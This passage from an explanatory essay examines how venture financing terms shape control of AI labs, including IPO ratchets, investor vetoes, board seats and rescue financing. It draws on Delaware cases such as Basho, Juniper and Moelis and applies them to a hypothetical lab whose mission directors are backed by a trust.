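If the offering falls short of either minimum, conversion requires consent from a specified proportion of the preferred holders. This gives them leverage when a company wants to list at a low price. Holders of the same proportion can also force a conversion at any other time. In *Greenmont v. Mary's Gone Crackers* (2012), a case that NVCA's drafters cite, one series argued that its right to veto changes to its own terms protected it from such a vote. The Delaware court disagreed, so a series that wants to decide its own conversion needs a charter term that gives it that right.

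The ordinary anti-dilution formula may not help an investor if the company lists at a low price, because the template lets drafters exempt shares sold in a qualifying offering. Some late investors therefore negotiate an *IPO ratchet*, a promise of extra shares if the company lists below a set price.

The payments company Square, for example, sold $180 million of Series E stock at $15.46 a share between September 2014 and October 2015, according to Fortune (2015). An internal summary published by the venture firm a16z (2015) puts the post-money valuation at $6 billion. Square then priced its 2015 listing at $9 a share (Square, 2015), $2 below the bottom of its expected range, valuing the company at about $3.2 billion.

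Series E holders were guaranteed $18.56 a share, 20% more than they had paid. Under the charter wording that SocketSite reproduces, each Series E share received its normal conversion plus ($18.56 − listing price) / listing price extra shares. At the $9 listing price, that was 1.06 extra shares, so each Series E share became 2.06 common shares, worth $18.56 in total. Series A and B investors had no such right (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), so the extra shares diluted them along with the employees.

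Before the final price was known, Fortune estimated that a listing at $12 would give Series E holders extra shares equal to 1.6% of the company. This is consistent with a ratchet on about 9.7 million shares, the number sold for the first $150 million of the round. At $9, the same holders would have received about 10.3 million extra shares, worth $93 million, or roughly 3% of the shares outstanding at the end of the year. Square (2016) recorded a $32.2 million "deemed dividend" on Series E, an accounting charge that increased the loss attributed to common stockholders.

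The effect on votes was probably only a little larger. Square's *S-1* explains that preferred stock would convert into Class B shares with ten votes each, while the public bought Class A shares with one vote each. If the extra shares from the ratchet were also Class B, they carried about 3.4% of the votes.

Square's ratchet moved few votes because its Series E investors had put in little compared with the company's value. The imaginary lab's Series C investors put in $1 billion. If they had an IPO ratchet that guaranteed $50 a share, a listing at $10 would give them 100 million common shares, and the founders and employees would fall from 60% of the votes to 33% before the lab sold any stock to the public.

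## Investor vetoes and board seats

After the $10 round and the usual anti-dilution adjustment, Series C would hold about 16% of the imaginary lab's votes, too few to win an ordinary vote. But if the charter gave Series C its own veto over new stock, its holders could still block the lab's next financing. Board seats give investors a different kind of power, because directors can initiate company actions as well as block them.

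### What investors can forbid

The table gives the main actions that the protective provisions in NVCA's template charter cover.

| Action that needs consent | When an AI lab might need to take it |
|---|---|
| Selling, merging or winding up the company | A buyer makes an offer |
| Amending the charter or bylaws | Almost any funding round, or a change to the mission structure |
| Issuing new stock or raising the number of authorised shares | A rescue financing |
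| Borrowing above a set amount | A loan to buy chips |
| Paying dividends or buying back shares | A buyout of an unhappy investor |
| Creating a subsidiary that the company does not wholly own | A joint venture with a cloud provider |
| Changing the number of directors | The addition of a mission director |

A rescue at $10 a share would trigger at least three of these vetoes, since it involves new stock, more authorised shares and a charter amendment. None of the vetoes covers research priorities, safety testing or model releases.

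Much of the bargaining is over optional wording. The veto over charter amendments can cover all of them, or only those that harm the preferred stock's rights. The broader version could let investors stop a lab from strengthening its mission structure even if the change didn't harm those rights. The veto over new stock can exclude stock that ranks below the existing preferred. The debt veto can exempt equipment leases, so a lab might need consent to borrow money to buy chips but not to lease them.

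Actual veto lists are often shorter. At Trados, the company in the Delaware case mentioned earlier, Series A investors could veto charter amendments, new shares, dividends, buybacks, changes to the number of directors and any change of control, according to the court's opinion.

The wording of a veto also affects the remedy if a company ignores it. In *Fletcher v. ION* (2010), a company had issued promissory notes without the consent its charter required. The Delaware court left the notes in place because cancelling them might have made the company insolvent and the investor could claim damages instead. The NVCA template now offers a clause that makes any unapproved act void from the beginning. In later cases with similar wording, Delaware courts have refused to weigh the harm to the company. Where such a clause applies, a rescue investor would be unwise to pay until the lab has obtained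 every required consent.

### One class or separate series

The charter also has to specify whose consent is required. If all preferred holders vote as a single class, the biggest investors decide. In that case, the new investor could consent alone after the $10 round and Series C would lose its veto, unless Series C had a full ratchet.

A separate vote for each series would preserve Series C's veto. It would also give a veto to the early investors, who would have supplied only 9% of preferred holders' total investment by then. Each extra series vote creates another group that can hold out for a better deal, so a company with many series has good reason to prefer a single class vote.

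### The class vote that Delaware law provides

Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives each class of stock a separate vote on a charter amendment that would

- change the number of authorised shares of that class,
- change the shares' par value (a nominal amount that has little to do with their price), or
- alter the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" in a way that harms it.

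If an amendment harms some series of a class but not the whole class, only the affected series vote.

A charter can remove only the first of these three votes, and investors have good reason to want it removed for common stock. As NVCA's drafters point out, common holders otherwise have an effective veto over any financing that requires more authorised common shares. The lab's founders and employees hold all its common stock, so they would keep that veto even after their share of the total vote had fallen to 30%.

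Preferred holders' default vote generally doesn't let them block a new series that ranks ahead of theirs, because Delaware courts reason that the new stock burdens the old stock without changing its terms. Investors who want to block senior stock therefore need an explicit protective provision.

In 2022, Fox and Snap amended their charters to protect officers from some damages claims. Holders of one class of each company's stock argued that they should have had a separate vote because the amendments took away one of their class's "special rights." Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024) reports that they lost. The right to sue an officer comes with stock of any class, so it was not specific to theirs.

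The same statute can protect a mission structure. If a trust owns a separate class of shares with the power to elect directors, an amendment removing that power would harm a special right of the class, so the trust could vote it down. Drafters who want stockholders to be able to end the power without an amendment can write an expiry into the shares' original terms. Section 242 also protects supermajority requirements. If a charter requires 85% of the votes for some action, stockholders need 85% to remove that requirement.

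To change its number of authorised shares, a listed company generally needs only more votes for the change than against it, rather than a majority of all outstanding stock, unless its charter expressly requires otherwise. Text that took effect in August 2026 clarifies that the usual charter clause on authorised shares does not count as such a requirement.

### Who fills the board

The NVCA template divides board seats among three groups. Preferred holders elect one or more *preferred directors*, common holders elect their own directors, and all stockholders together elect the rest, with preferred stock counted as if converted to common. Only the class that elects a preferred or common director can remove that director without cause. If the class leaves a seat empty, no one else can fill it.

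The voting agreement specifies who chooses directors, for example by letting the lead Series C investor choose the preferred director. The charter's rule on empty seats supports this agreement by preventing stockholders outside the class from filling the seat.

The number of directors can matter as much as who elects them. Companies usually set it in their bylaws, which stockholders can amend without a proposal from the board. After the $10 round, the lab's investors would together have at least 70% of the votes. If neither the charter nor a contract fixed the size of the board, they could enlarge it from five to seven and elect both new directors. The three mission directors would keep their seats but lose their majority. A right to elect a majority of the board, which Anthropic's LTBT has, is therefore safer than a right to elect three directors.

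Suppose the lab's board has three mission directors, its chief executive and a preferred director. The mission directors can outvote the other two, but investors can negotiate for certain board decisions to require the preferred director's approval. The template charter suggests this for borrowing, share buybacks and employee stock plans, and NVCA's standard investors' rights agreement has a further list. Such lists often include hiring and dismissing executives, entering a new line of business and licensing important technology. If the list covers dismissing executives, the mission directors cannot dismiss the chief executive without the preferred director's approval.

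A supermajority rule can have a similar effect. Three mission directors on a board of five hold 60% of the votes, so they would need a fourth vote under any threshold above that.

NVCA describes approval by a preferred director as a common compromise between a stockholder veto and an ordinary board vote, because directors owe duties to the company and all its stockholders, while a stockholder can generally give or refuse consent in its own interest. If a preferred director blocked a rescue financing so that their own fund could offer a worse one, other stockholders would have grounds to sue. A suit would be much less likely to succeed if the fund had instead refused consent as a stockholder.

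Some investors settle for an *observer*, who attends board meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote. An observer can still help the investor in a negotiation, because the observer will know roughly when the lab will run out of money.

### How control moves from founders to investors

Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, traced the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with the notices that companies file with regulators after selling shares privately, then classified the remaining directors by hand as investors, executives or independents. The average board had 4.5 members, of whom about two were investors, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independents.

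After the first financing, executives controlled 48% of boards and investors 20%. Neither group controlled the other 32%, where independent directors usually had the deciding vote. After the second, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director. By the fourth, investors controlled 62% of boards. Founders' shrinking stakes explain part of this shift, but the shift persisted when Ewens and Malenko accounted for ownership.

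They also found that investors got less control when founders had more bargaining power. Among companies that first raised money in 2003, investors controlled about 60% of boards after the second round. For companies that first raised money in 2013, when far more private capital was available, the figure was about 25%. Amazon created a natural experiment in 2006 when it began renting out computing power, so that some kinds of start-up no longer had to buy much hardware. Investors became less likely to control the boards of those start-ups, relative to other start-ups.

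By contrast, an AI lab that trains large models needs an enormous amount of hardware. If the relationship also holds in reverse, such a lab should find it hard to keep investors from controlling its board, unless many of them are competing to invest. Many investors have competed to fund the largest labs so far, so the makeup of those labs' boards may be weak evidence of what they would have to concede in a bad market.

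The comparison is imperfect in other ways. Ewens and Malenko treat all of a company's investors as one group with the same interests, but the interests of Series C and the early investors differ. Their method would count mission directors as independent, but the independent directors in their data seem to have been mainly mediators and advisers. They were more common, for instance, when an early investor had a record of replacing chief executives. Few of these boards would have resembled one with an outside majority meant to protect a mission.

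### Control that depends on performance

Investors can also agree in advance to take control only if the company does badly. The best-known evidence comes from Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), who read the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies. Fourteen venture capital firms supplied the contracts, which date from 1986 to 1999. Kaplan and Stromberg already had relationships with these firms, which may have been larger and better established than average.

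Investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of these financings, founders did in 14%, and neither did in 61%. If the company ran into trouble, contract terms would give investors a board majority in 36%. Investors had a majority of stockholder votes in 53% of financings if managers met all their targets and earned all their shares, and in 69% if they did not.

Some of the triggers were specific. One company had to give its investors three more board seats if its net worth fell below a set level. Another had to give its investors a board majority if it failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Kaplan and Stromberg conclude that investors generally gain full control when a company performs poorly and give up most of their control when it does very well.

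Ewens and Malenko point out, though, that board control depended on financial performance in only one of the 213 financings. In 19%, investors gained board rights if the company missed a dividend or failed to buy back their shares on demand. Investors had such buyback rights in 79% of the financings and could typically use them after about five years. A company in trouble would rarely have had the cash to buy back the shares, so the deadline worked much like a performance test.

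Buyback rights of this kind are often absent now, judging by a drafting note in NVCA's template. A modern lab might therefore have a terrible year without investors gaining any contractual right to control its board. They would have to negotiate for control when the lab next sought funding.

### Vetoes when the cash is running out

A veto ordinarily does little for an investor who wants change. Ewens and Malenko explain that preferred holders can use one to block a sale or a financing, but only the board can initiate either. They cite Broughman and Fried's earlier research on company sales, which found that common holders were more likely to be paid something before investors received their full preference when investors did not control the board. Investors who lacked the votes to approve a sale had to give up some of their proceeds to win the other directors' support.

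A veto is much more powerful when the company is short of cash, because the company can no longer do nothing. Suppose the lab has three months of cash left. An outsider offers $1 billion at $10 a share, but the Series C investors refuse consent and offer the same amount at $5 a share.

| | Outsider's offer at $10 | Series C's offer at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 100 million | 200 million |
| Common holders' votes | 30% | 20% |
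| Series C's votes | 10% | 73% |
| Value of common stock at the new price | $600 million | $300 million |

(These figures leave out anti-dilution adjustments.)

The founders and employees would much prefer the outsider's offer, but the Series C investors can block it. If the lab then failed and its assets sold for $400 million, the Series C investors would receive $333 million and common shareholders would receive nothing. So the founders and employees should accept $5 a share if they believe the Series C investors will let the lab fail.

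Series C's threat to refuse is somewhat credible, because its existing shares would be worth only $200 million on conversion at the outsider's price, less than it would get if the lab failed. Refusing would still be a gamble, because Series C would give up the chance of collecting its full $1 billion preference if the lab recovered. The early investors also have a veto, but their threat is weaker because they would receive only $67 million in a failure. Investors' leverage here depends more on how well they would do without a deal than on how many votes they have.

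The law sets some limit on how investors can use their vetoes. In the Basho case, a Delaware court held an investor liable after the investor used its blocking rights to cut a company off from other funding.

The mission directors could still decline to propose the Series C investors' offer if they would really rather close the lab than accept it. But closing the lab could leave its models and staff to a buyer with no mission, which the Series C investors have presumably considered.

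### A merger that got round a veto

Investors who control the board can sometimes defeat other investors' vetoes. That happened at Juniper Financial, a credit card company in Delaware. Benchmark Capital, a venture firm, had invested $25 million in Juniper's first two series of preferred stock. In 2001 the Canadian bank CIBC invested $145 million in a third series, which gave it a majority of the votes and the right to choose six of the eleven directors.

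Juniper's charter gave the earlier investors a class vote before the company could authorise or issue stock that ranked equal to or above theirs. Each of their series also had its own vote on changes that materially harmed its rights. CIBC could waive these votes, but not if the waiver would reduce the earlier investors' liquidation preference or other economic rights.

By early 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, and only CIBC was willing to provide it. The earlier investors could have blocked a charter amendment to create the new senior stock, so Juniper instead arranged for one of its subsidiaries to merge into it. Juniper would survive the merger with a new charter, and the earlier investors' shares would turn into new ones with much weaker terms. Their total liquidation preference would fall from about $115 million to $15 million. Their stake would fall from about 29% to 7% once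 CIBC had bought its new stock, and CIBC would have more than 90% of the votes.

In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002), Benchmark asked the court to stop the merger, and Vice Chancellor Noble refused the day before it was due to take place. Delaware law provides separate procedures for charter amendments and mergers, and the vetoes Benchmark relied on did not mention mergers. A neighbouring clause did, which suggested that the drafters had known how to include them. In *Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court had also told drafters what to write if they wanted a veto to cover changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

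Noble agreed with Benchmark on one point, that the company would need a class vote to issue the new senior shares because it would issue them after the merger. But he thought CIBC could probably waive this vote, because the limits on its waiver power were ambiguous and Delaware courts expect preferred holders' special rights to be "clearly expressed". The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2003.

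Benchmark had experienced lawyers and could have bought some of the new stock itself, so it deserves only limited sympathy. Without the $50 million, Juniper would probably have gone into liquidation, leaving Benchmark's shares worth little or nothing. A veto would mainly have let Benchmark demand better terms from CIBC.

The NVCA template now closes this gap with protective provisions that cover actions taken directly or indirectly, including by merger, and that list mergers as a separate action requiring consent. Less careful drafting can still leave mergers uncovered. In *SBTS v. NRC Group* (2019), a Delaware court found that a set of protective provisions did not cover a merger that turned preferred stock into common stock of a new parent company.

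A mission body that relies on Delaware's default class vote to protect its special shares has the same gap, because that vote covers amendments but not mergers. Investors can't exploit the gap while mission directors hold a majority, since the board has to approve a merger. If investors gained control of the board, they could try what CIBC did. The mission body therefore needs a veto that expressly covers mergers, and it needs to secure that veto before a dispute arises.

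### Contracts that bind the board

Investors often have vetoes in private contracts as well as in the charter. For a few months in 2024, it was unclear how many of the contractual vetoes were valid. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, had signed an agreement giving its founder, Ken Moelis, extensive governance rights. A pension fund that owned shares sued. According to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that parts of the agreement were invalid because they interfered with the board's power to manage the company.

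The board's power to manage the company comes from section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows exceptions in the charter. The founder's rights were in a contract instead, as are many venture investors' rights, including the lists of decisions that need a preferred director's approval.

Delaware's legislature responded within months by passing Section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. It lets a company promise current or prospective stockholders that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with the approval of a named person or body. The board must decide what the company should receive in return. The promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law would not have allowed the same term in a charter. Directors still owe their usual duties when they agree to such a contract and when they carry it out.

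The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 ruling because the pension fund had sued too late, about nine years after the company signed the agreement. The delay mattered only because the court considered the terms *voidable* (open to challenge for a limited time) rather than *void* (never having any effect). O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that the test was whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same result, even if the way it chose was wrong.

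The court did not decide whether the terms would have survived a prompt challenge, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court also did not address the substance of the new section. Anyone who challenges an old agreement now has to explain the delay, and Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) expects the ruling to make it harder in practice for stockholders to attack stockholder agreements as invalid on their face.

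Section 122(18) makes it fairly easy for a lab in a hurry to grant investors vetoes by contract. Unlike a new charter veto, a contractual veto requires only the board's approval, and a private company may never have to publish it. Mission directors therefore need to read the side agreements to a rescue as closely as the charter amendment. A trust or foundation that owns shares can ask the lab for the same kind of promise, because it is a stockholder too. But investors cannot use a contract to cancel a mission body's right under the charter to fill certain seats.

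## Rescue financing and the terms new investors can demand

An outsider who offers to rescue the imaginary lab can make its investment conditional on almost anything, including things that no existing investor has a right to, such as the mission directors' resignations. It has this power because it can withhold its money, even though it has no veto, board seat or contract with the company.

### From cash shortage to closing

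A lab that is running out of cash normally asks its existing investors first, since they know the business. Other investors take a refusal as a bad sign, and Weiss (2026) points out in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* that existing investors' hesitation can make it much harder to raise money elsewhere on reasonable terms.

Investors who are willing to help but can't yet agree on a price may offer a *bridge loan*, a short-term loan that usually converts into stock in the next round. This gives the lab more time, but the lender ranks ahead of every stockholder, and if it releases the money in monthly instalments, the lab needs its continued approval to receive each one.

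The investor then offers a term sheet, which usually includes a binding promise by the lab not to seek other offers for several weeks while the investor inspects its business. The lab spends cash throughout those weeks, so it is less able to refuse if the investor asks for a lower price at the end.

The final contract lists *conditions to closing*, and the investor owes nothing until the lab meets them. The lab might have to adopt a new charter with a senior liquidation preference, get waivers of anti-dilution adjustments, hand over signed resignations from named directors and reserve new stock options for staff. It then collects the necessary consents. On closing day, the lab files the charter in Delaware, the resignations take effect and the investor sends the money.

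The existing stockholders therefore vote on the new charter with their old percentages. The outsider has no vote, but it doesn't need one, because it can refuse to invest if they reject the charter.

### Why new money wants to rank first

If the outsider's new shares ranked equally with the old preferred stock and the company sold for its $2 billion post-money value, part of the outsider's $1 billion would in effect go to paying the old investors' claims.

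Economists use the term *debt overhang* for cases where old claims absorb so much of the benefit of new money that nobody wants to provide it, even if the company is worth saving. *Changing the Nexus* (Bengtsson and Sensoy, 2009) applies the idea to venture capital, where liquidation preferences work much like debt. A new investor can avoid the problem by ranking ahead of the old investors or persuading them to give up their preferences.

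The table shows a $2 billion sale just after closing, assuming that the old investors have waived any anti-dilution adjustment.

| New investor's terms | New investor | Series C | Early preferred | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranking | $909 million | $909 million | $182 million | $0 |
| Senior preference | $1 billion | $833 million | $167 million | $0 |
| Senior preference, old preferred converted to common | $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $600 million |

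With a senior preference, the outsider gets its money back, but founders and employees still receive nothing, because the preferences total $2.2 billion. Their shares are worth something only if the company sells for more than that, and the sale price must reach $2.8 billion before each share is worth the $10 that the outsider paid. If the outsider also obtained a 3x multiple, common stock would be worth nothing in a sale below $4.2 billion.

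### Forced conversion and pay-to-play

The last row of the table is a *recapitalisation*, in which the lab converts all the old preferred stock into common. The outsider receives the same $1 billion as with a senior preference alone. Series C loses $633 million, most of which goes to the founders and employees, and even the early investors gain $33 million. The outsider, the founders and the early investors therefore have reason to act together against Series C.

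They still need its consent if the charter requires more than half of the preferred stock to approve a conversion, because Series C owns exactly half. (Some companies use a *reverse split* instead. The old investors forfeit some of their shares, but the remaining shares keep their rights.)

A *pay-to-play* term puts pressure on each investor separately. The sample clause in NVCA's template charter converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock into common if the investor doesn't contribute a specified amount to certain later rounds. If that amount is proportional to ownership, the Series C investors, who own 20% of the lab, have to put $200 million into the $1 billion round. If they do, they get new stock on the same terms as the outsider and keep their old $1 billion preference. If they don't, they lose the preference, their share of the preferred stock's veto and their protection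 against future down rounds.

The threat of losing their rights gives existing investors a strong incentive to pay into a rescue round, but some may not have the money. A venture fund with little cash left can lose its rights even if it thinks the rescue is a bargain.

If the charter has no pay-to-play term, the lab has to add one by amendment, and the investors it would penalise may be able to block it. Usually, investors who plan to contribute approve the amendment and impose it on those who don't. At the lab, Series C could block this too, unless some of its own members voted for the amendment. A merger like the one at Juniper might bypass a badly drafted veto.

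In a rescue, existing investors must therefore often choose between contributing more money and losing the powers described in the earlier sections. A mission body with special shares would have no preferred stock to lose under a pay-to-play term, but if it had been counting on sympathetic early investors to use their veto, it would lose some of that support.

### New options and disguised down rounds

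A down round can leave employees with options to buy stock at far more than it is worth. New investors want the staff to stay, so they often ask for an *option-pool refresh*, a new reserve of shares for employee options. They usually want the company to create it before they invest, so that only the existing holders bear the dilution.

Suppose the outsider wants half of the lab and a new employee option pool equal to 10% of all shares. The existing 100 million shares then make up the other 40%, so the total is 250 million. The outsider gets 125 million of them and pays $8 a share instead of $10. Because unexercised options carry no votes, the outsider starts with 55.6% of the votes, compared with exactly half in the original deal. The pool looks like a benefit for employees, but it gives the outsider a majority, at least until employees exercise enough options.

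The lab could also issue *penny warrants* to avoid the embarrassment of a "down round" label. Gunderson Dettmer's *Bridging a Valuation Divide* describes these as rights to buy shares for about a cent each, which give an investor more stock for nearly the same money. They typically still trigger anti-dilution adjustments.

For example, the lab could sell the outsider 20 million preferred shares at the old price of $50 and add warrants for 80 million common shares. The outsider would still pay $1 billion for 100 million shares, but the headline post-money value would be $6 billion instead of $2 billion. The outsider would start with only 17% of the votes and could reach 50% at any time by paying $800,000 to exercise the warrants.

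This version is also worse for the founders and employees, because the outsider could keep its preference on the preferred shares and be paid as a common holder on the rest. In a later $5 billion sale, common holders would receive $1.13 billion, compared with $1.33 billion if the lab had accepted $10 a share (again ignoring adjustments).

### How often rescues rewrite old rights

Bengtsson and Sensoy compared 227 venture contracts, most of them from 2006 and 2007, with the previous contract at the same company. They looked at six terms that affect investors' payouts. In 58% of cases, the new contract matched the old one on all six. New stock ranked ahead of the previous round's stock in 45% of cases and equally in the rest. Previous investors forfeited shares or had their stock converted to a junior class in only 6%.

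Those averages come mostly from healthy companies, since 78% of the rounds were at a higher valuation than the one before. When the valuation had not risen, new contracts more often gave investors better terms, new stock more often ranked first, and old investors more often forfeited their rights. Forfeiture was also more common when a new investor joined the round. Debt overhang explains this pattern better than bargaining power alone, because a powerful investor could simply have demanded a lower price. In the published version, Sensoy (2015) reports that after poor performance, existing investors tend either to grant new ones senior claims or to forfeit their own rights altogether.

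Pay-to-play terms appeared in 23% of the contracts. Bengtsson and Sensoy's work is good evidence that rescue investors rewrite financial claims, but it is only indirect evidence about control because they had no comparable data on votes or board seats.

Harsh terms become more or less common as the market changes. 1984 Ventures' *Structured and Down Rounds*, an investor's handbook, describes rounds with extra preferences, warrants and pay-to-play terms as nearly absent for almost a decade, until late-stage companies that had raised money at 2021 prices ran into trouble. DealMaker, which sells an alternative to venture capital and so has a reason to stress the drawbacks of venture money, describes liquidation preferences as "stacking" in 2026. The law-firm figures for 2026 in the section on preferences show much milder terms overall. Both could be right, because a few distressed companies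 can receive harsh terms in a year when most companies do well.

### Removing the lab's mission directors

Suppose the outsider will invest only if all three mission directors resign and the lab amends its charter so that stockholders elect their successors. If a trust elects the mission directors through special shares, resignations alone achieve little, because the trust can fill the seats again the next day. The outsider needs the amendment as well, and the lab needs these approvals before closing:

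| Approval | Minimum | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Three of five directors | The three mission directors, if they stay united |
| Vote of all stockholders | More than 50% of the votes | Founders and employees, who have 60% |
| Consent of the preferred stock | More than half | Series C or the early investors |
| Class vote of the special shares | More than half of the class | The trust |

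On paper, the mission is well protected. The outsider needs at least one mission director and the trust to agree, and no combination of investors can replace them. If no special shares backed the mission directors' seats, the last row would disappear, and the outcome would depend on the other three rows.

The founders and employees could block the amendment before closing, but the outsider can offer them a financial incentive to support it. If the outsider insists on converting the old preferred stock to common, their shares are worth $600 million at the round's price instead of nothing. It can also add a generous option pool. Some employees would refuse anyway because they joined for the mission, but if every investor supports the amendment, opponents need at least 50 million of the 60 million common shares to block it.

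The Series C investors would like to block the conversion that makes the deal attractive to employees, but they have no particular reason to protect the mission directors. They might agree to the directors' removal in return for keeping part of their preference. The early investors have less to lose from the conversion and would probably be easier to persuade.

That leaves the trust and the mission directors, whose refusal could close the lab. The outsider might offer a compromise, such as letting them stay but allowing a large supermajority of stockholders to remove them later. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) presents such a power as a way to reduce the risk that mission bodies harm investors while defeating their own mission. Granting it would be dangerous for the lab's trust, because the same financing raises investors' share of the votes from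 40% to 70%.

### Funding in stages and pressure on safety

An investor may care more about when the lab releases its next model than about who sits on the board. Weiss argues that investors can influence release decisions without formal control, because they supply money in stages and a start-up depends on them more as its cash runs down. An investor could refuse further funding unless the company released a product before making it safe. Large technology companies that supply both money and computing power have even more leverage.

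Weiss tests this with a simple model. A mission body that cares only about society controls a start-up with one product. Releasing the product now has a social value of V. Adding a safety feature first would increase that value by 10 but reduce profit. The investor threatens to withhold all funding unless the company releases the product immediately. Without funding, the company would close, which has a value of 0.

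| Value if released now (V) | Value with the feature | Choice without the threat | Choice under the threat | Social loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Close the company | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without it | 10 |

In the last row, the mission body gives way even though it is honest and completely independent of the investors, because a less safe product is better for society than no product. Weiss concludes that only a mission body determined to minimise risk whatever the consequences could resist this pressure, and that such a body would harm society in other ways.

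The mission body's choice depends heavily on the value of closing. If a careless buyer would acquire the lab's models and staff, closing might have a value of −8 instead of 0. The mission body would then release the product in the middle row, even though it knew the product was harmful.

A possible second funder has the opposite effect. Suppose a mission body that refuses has a probability p of finding another investor who will pay for the safety feature. In the last row, refusing is worth 15p on average and giving way is worth 5, so the mission body should refuse if p is greater than one third, even if it has no rival offer yet.

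Investors have recently competed to fund the best AI companies. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes AI financings in which this competition let founders cut back investors' vetoes. In some, investors can block a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money. Some common shareholders have also obtained vetoes of their own, which is historically unusual. But these terms were negotiated in a boom, whereas a lab that needs a rescue probably has few bidders, and they may all want a faster release.

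Founders and staff can also threaten to leave. Weiss notes that investors might be left with an empty shell, so a valuable founder's threat to quit over safety could be as serious as an investor's threat to withhold money. In a rescue, employees' old stock may be nearly worthless, which gives them less reason to stay.

The ability of staff to leave protects safety only if the people who are hardest to replace care more about safety than the investors do. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, almost all the company's employees threatened to quit unless he returned. The board reinstated him five days later. The employees' threat limited the power of the board that was supposed to protect the mission.

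### Stability AI's rescue

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, needed new money in 2024 after spending heavily on computing. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive and left the board in March. In June, a group of investors that included Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, put in new funds. Parker became executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who also invested, became chief executive. According to press reports at the time, the investors provided about $80 million and suppliers forgave roughly $100 million of debt.

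The Stability AI deal is weak evidence that investors can force out mission directors, because the company had no mission structure comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's and Mostaque had left three months before it announced the deal. The deal does show how quickly new leaders can arrive with new money. The reported debt relief also suggests that a lab's suppliers may have as much say over its survival as its investors do, since a cloud provider that owns no shares could prevent a rescue by refusing to forgive a debt.

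### When a court will review a rescue

Delaware judges normally defer to directors' business decisions under the *business judgment rule*. If someone who controls the company is on both sides of a deal, judges generally apply a much stricter test, *entire fairness*, which requires the controller to prove that the process and the price were fair.

A stockholder that doesn't control the company generally owes no duties to the other stockholders. An outsider with no shares is safer still, because it is bargaining over its own money. Courts may therefore apply little review to even the harshest terms an outsider demands, while an existing investor who funds a rescue can be sued over milder ones.

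#### Basho

Basho Technologies, a database software company, was spending its cash quickly. By June 2012, the investment firm Georgetown held most of Basho's Series F preferred stock, which carried a veto over new stock of equal or higher rank. Chester Davenport, who led Georgetown and sat on Basho's board, told colleagues that Georgetown was now "the sole life line of the Company for money". In *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2018) describes how Davenport used that position.

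Georgetown vetoed a $10 million offer from another venture firm and lent Basho money instead. Basho was entitled to draw $1.5 million a month, but Georgetown paid only the first request on time and delayed the next three by several weeks to make managers cooperate. In November 2013 Georgetown proposed a Series G round with a 3x preference, cumulative dividends of 8% and the right to choose five of seven directors, and gave the board 72 hours to respond. A committee of directors rejected the terms but gave in after Davenport threatened to cut off the loan.

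A rival then offered $12.5 million in cash for stock with a 2x preference. Georgetown strung the rival along until Basho was nearly out of money, then resubmitted its own proposal and demanded an answer in less than 20 hours. The board accepted. Georgetown's investment was nominally about $10 million, but only about $2.6 million was new cash, and the rest was its converted loan.

Laster found that Georgetown had controlled Basho for purposes of this deal and had failed to prove that the deal was fair. He awarded about $17.5 million in damages for the financing and $2.8 million for later misconduct, plus interest. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

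Laster stressed that Georgetown's veto alone would not have made it a controller. He relied on the veto in combination with late loan payments, false information, threats against managers and influence over the investment bank that was looking for buyers and funding. An investor that only refused consent and waited would have been much harder to sue successfully.

Georgetown also did badly out of the deal. Other investors saw its behaviour as a warning and put only $67,500 into Series G in the first couple of months. In late 2015 an outside firm offered to lead a $25 million round if every earlier series, including Georgetown's, was converted to common stock. That deal fell through, and Basho's stock eventually became worthless.

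#### Nine Systems

Stockholders who challenged Nine Systems' 2002 recapitalisation won their case but received no damages. The company was short of money, and the recapitalisation diluted its smaller stockholders. According to Morris Nichols' *Court of Chancery Finds Breach of Fiduciary Duty in Private Company Recapitalization* (2014), three investors owned 54% of the equity and over 90% of the senior debt. Their nominees and the chief executive filled four of the five board seats. One investor's colleague valued the company at $4 million in what he admitted was a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

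Four years later the company sold for about $175 million, and minority stockholders sued. In 2014 Vice Chancellor Noble found that $4 million had been a fair value because the equity had been worth nothing. He still held that the investors and their directors had breached their duties. They had hired no independent adviser, the board did not know where the valuation came from, and nobody had asked for the one independent director's views.

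Noble considered the plaintiffs' estimate of their losses too speculative and awarded no damages, though the court did award legal fees. Law360's *Del. Justices Uphold No-Damages Ruling On 'Unfair' Deal* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the denial of damages. A lawsuit is therefore a poor substitute for a veto. A mission body that lost its board seats in an unfair rescue might wait years for a ruling, and the loss of a mission would be even harder to value than a lost stake.

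#### The 2025 amendments

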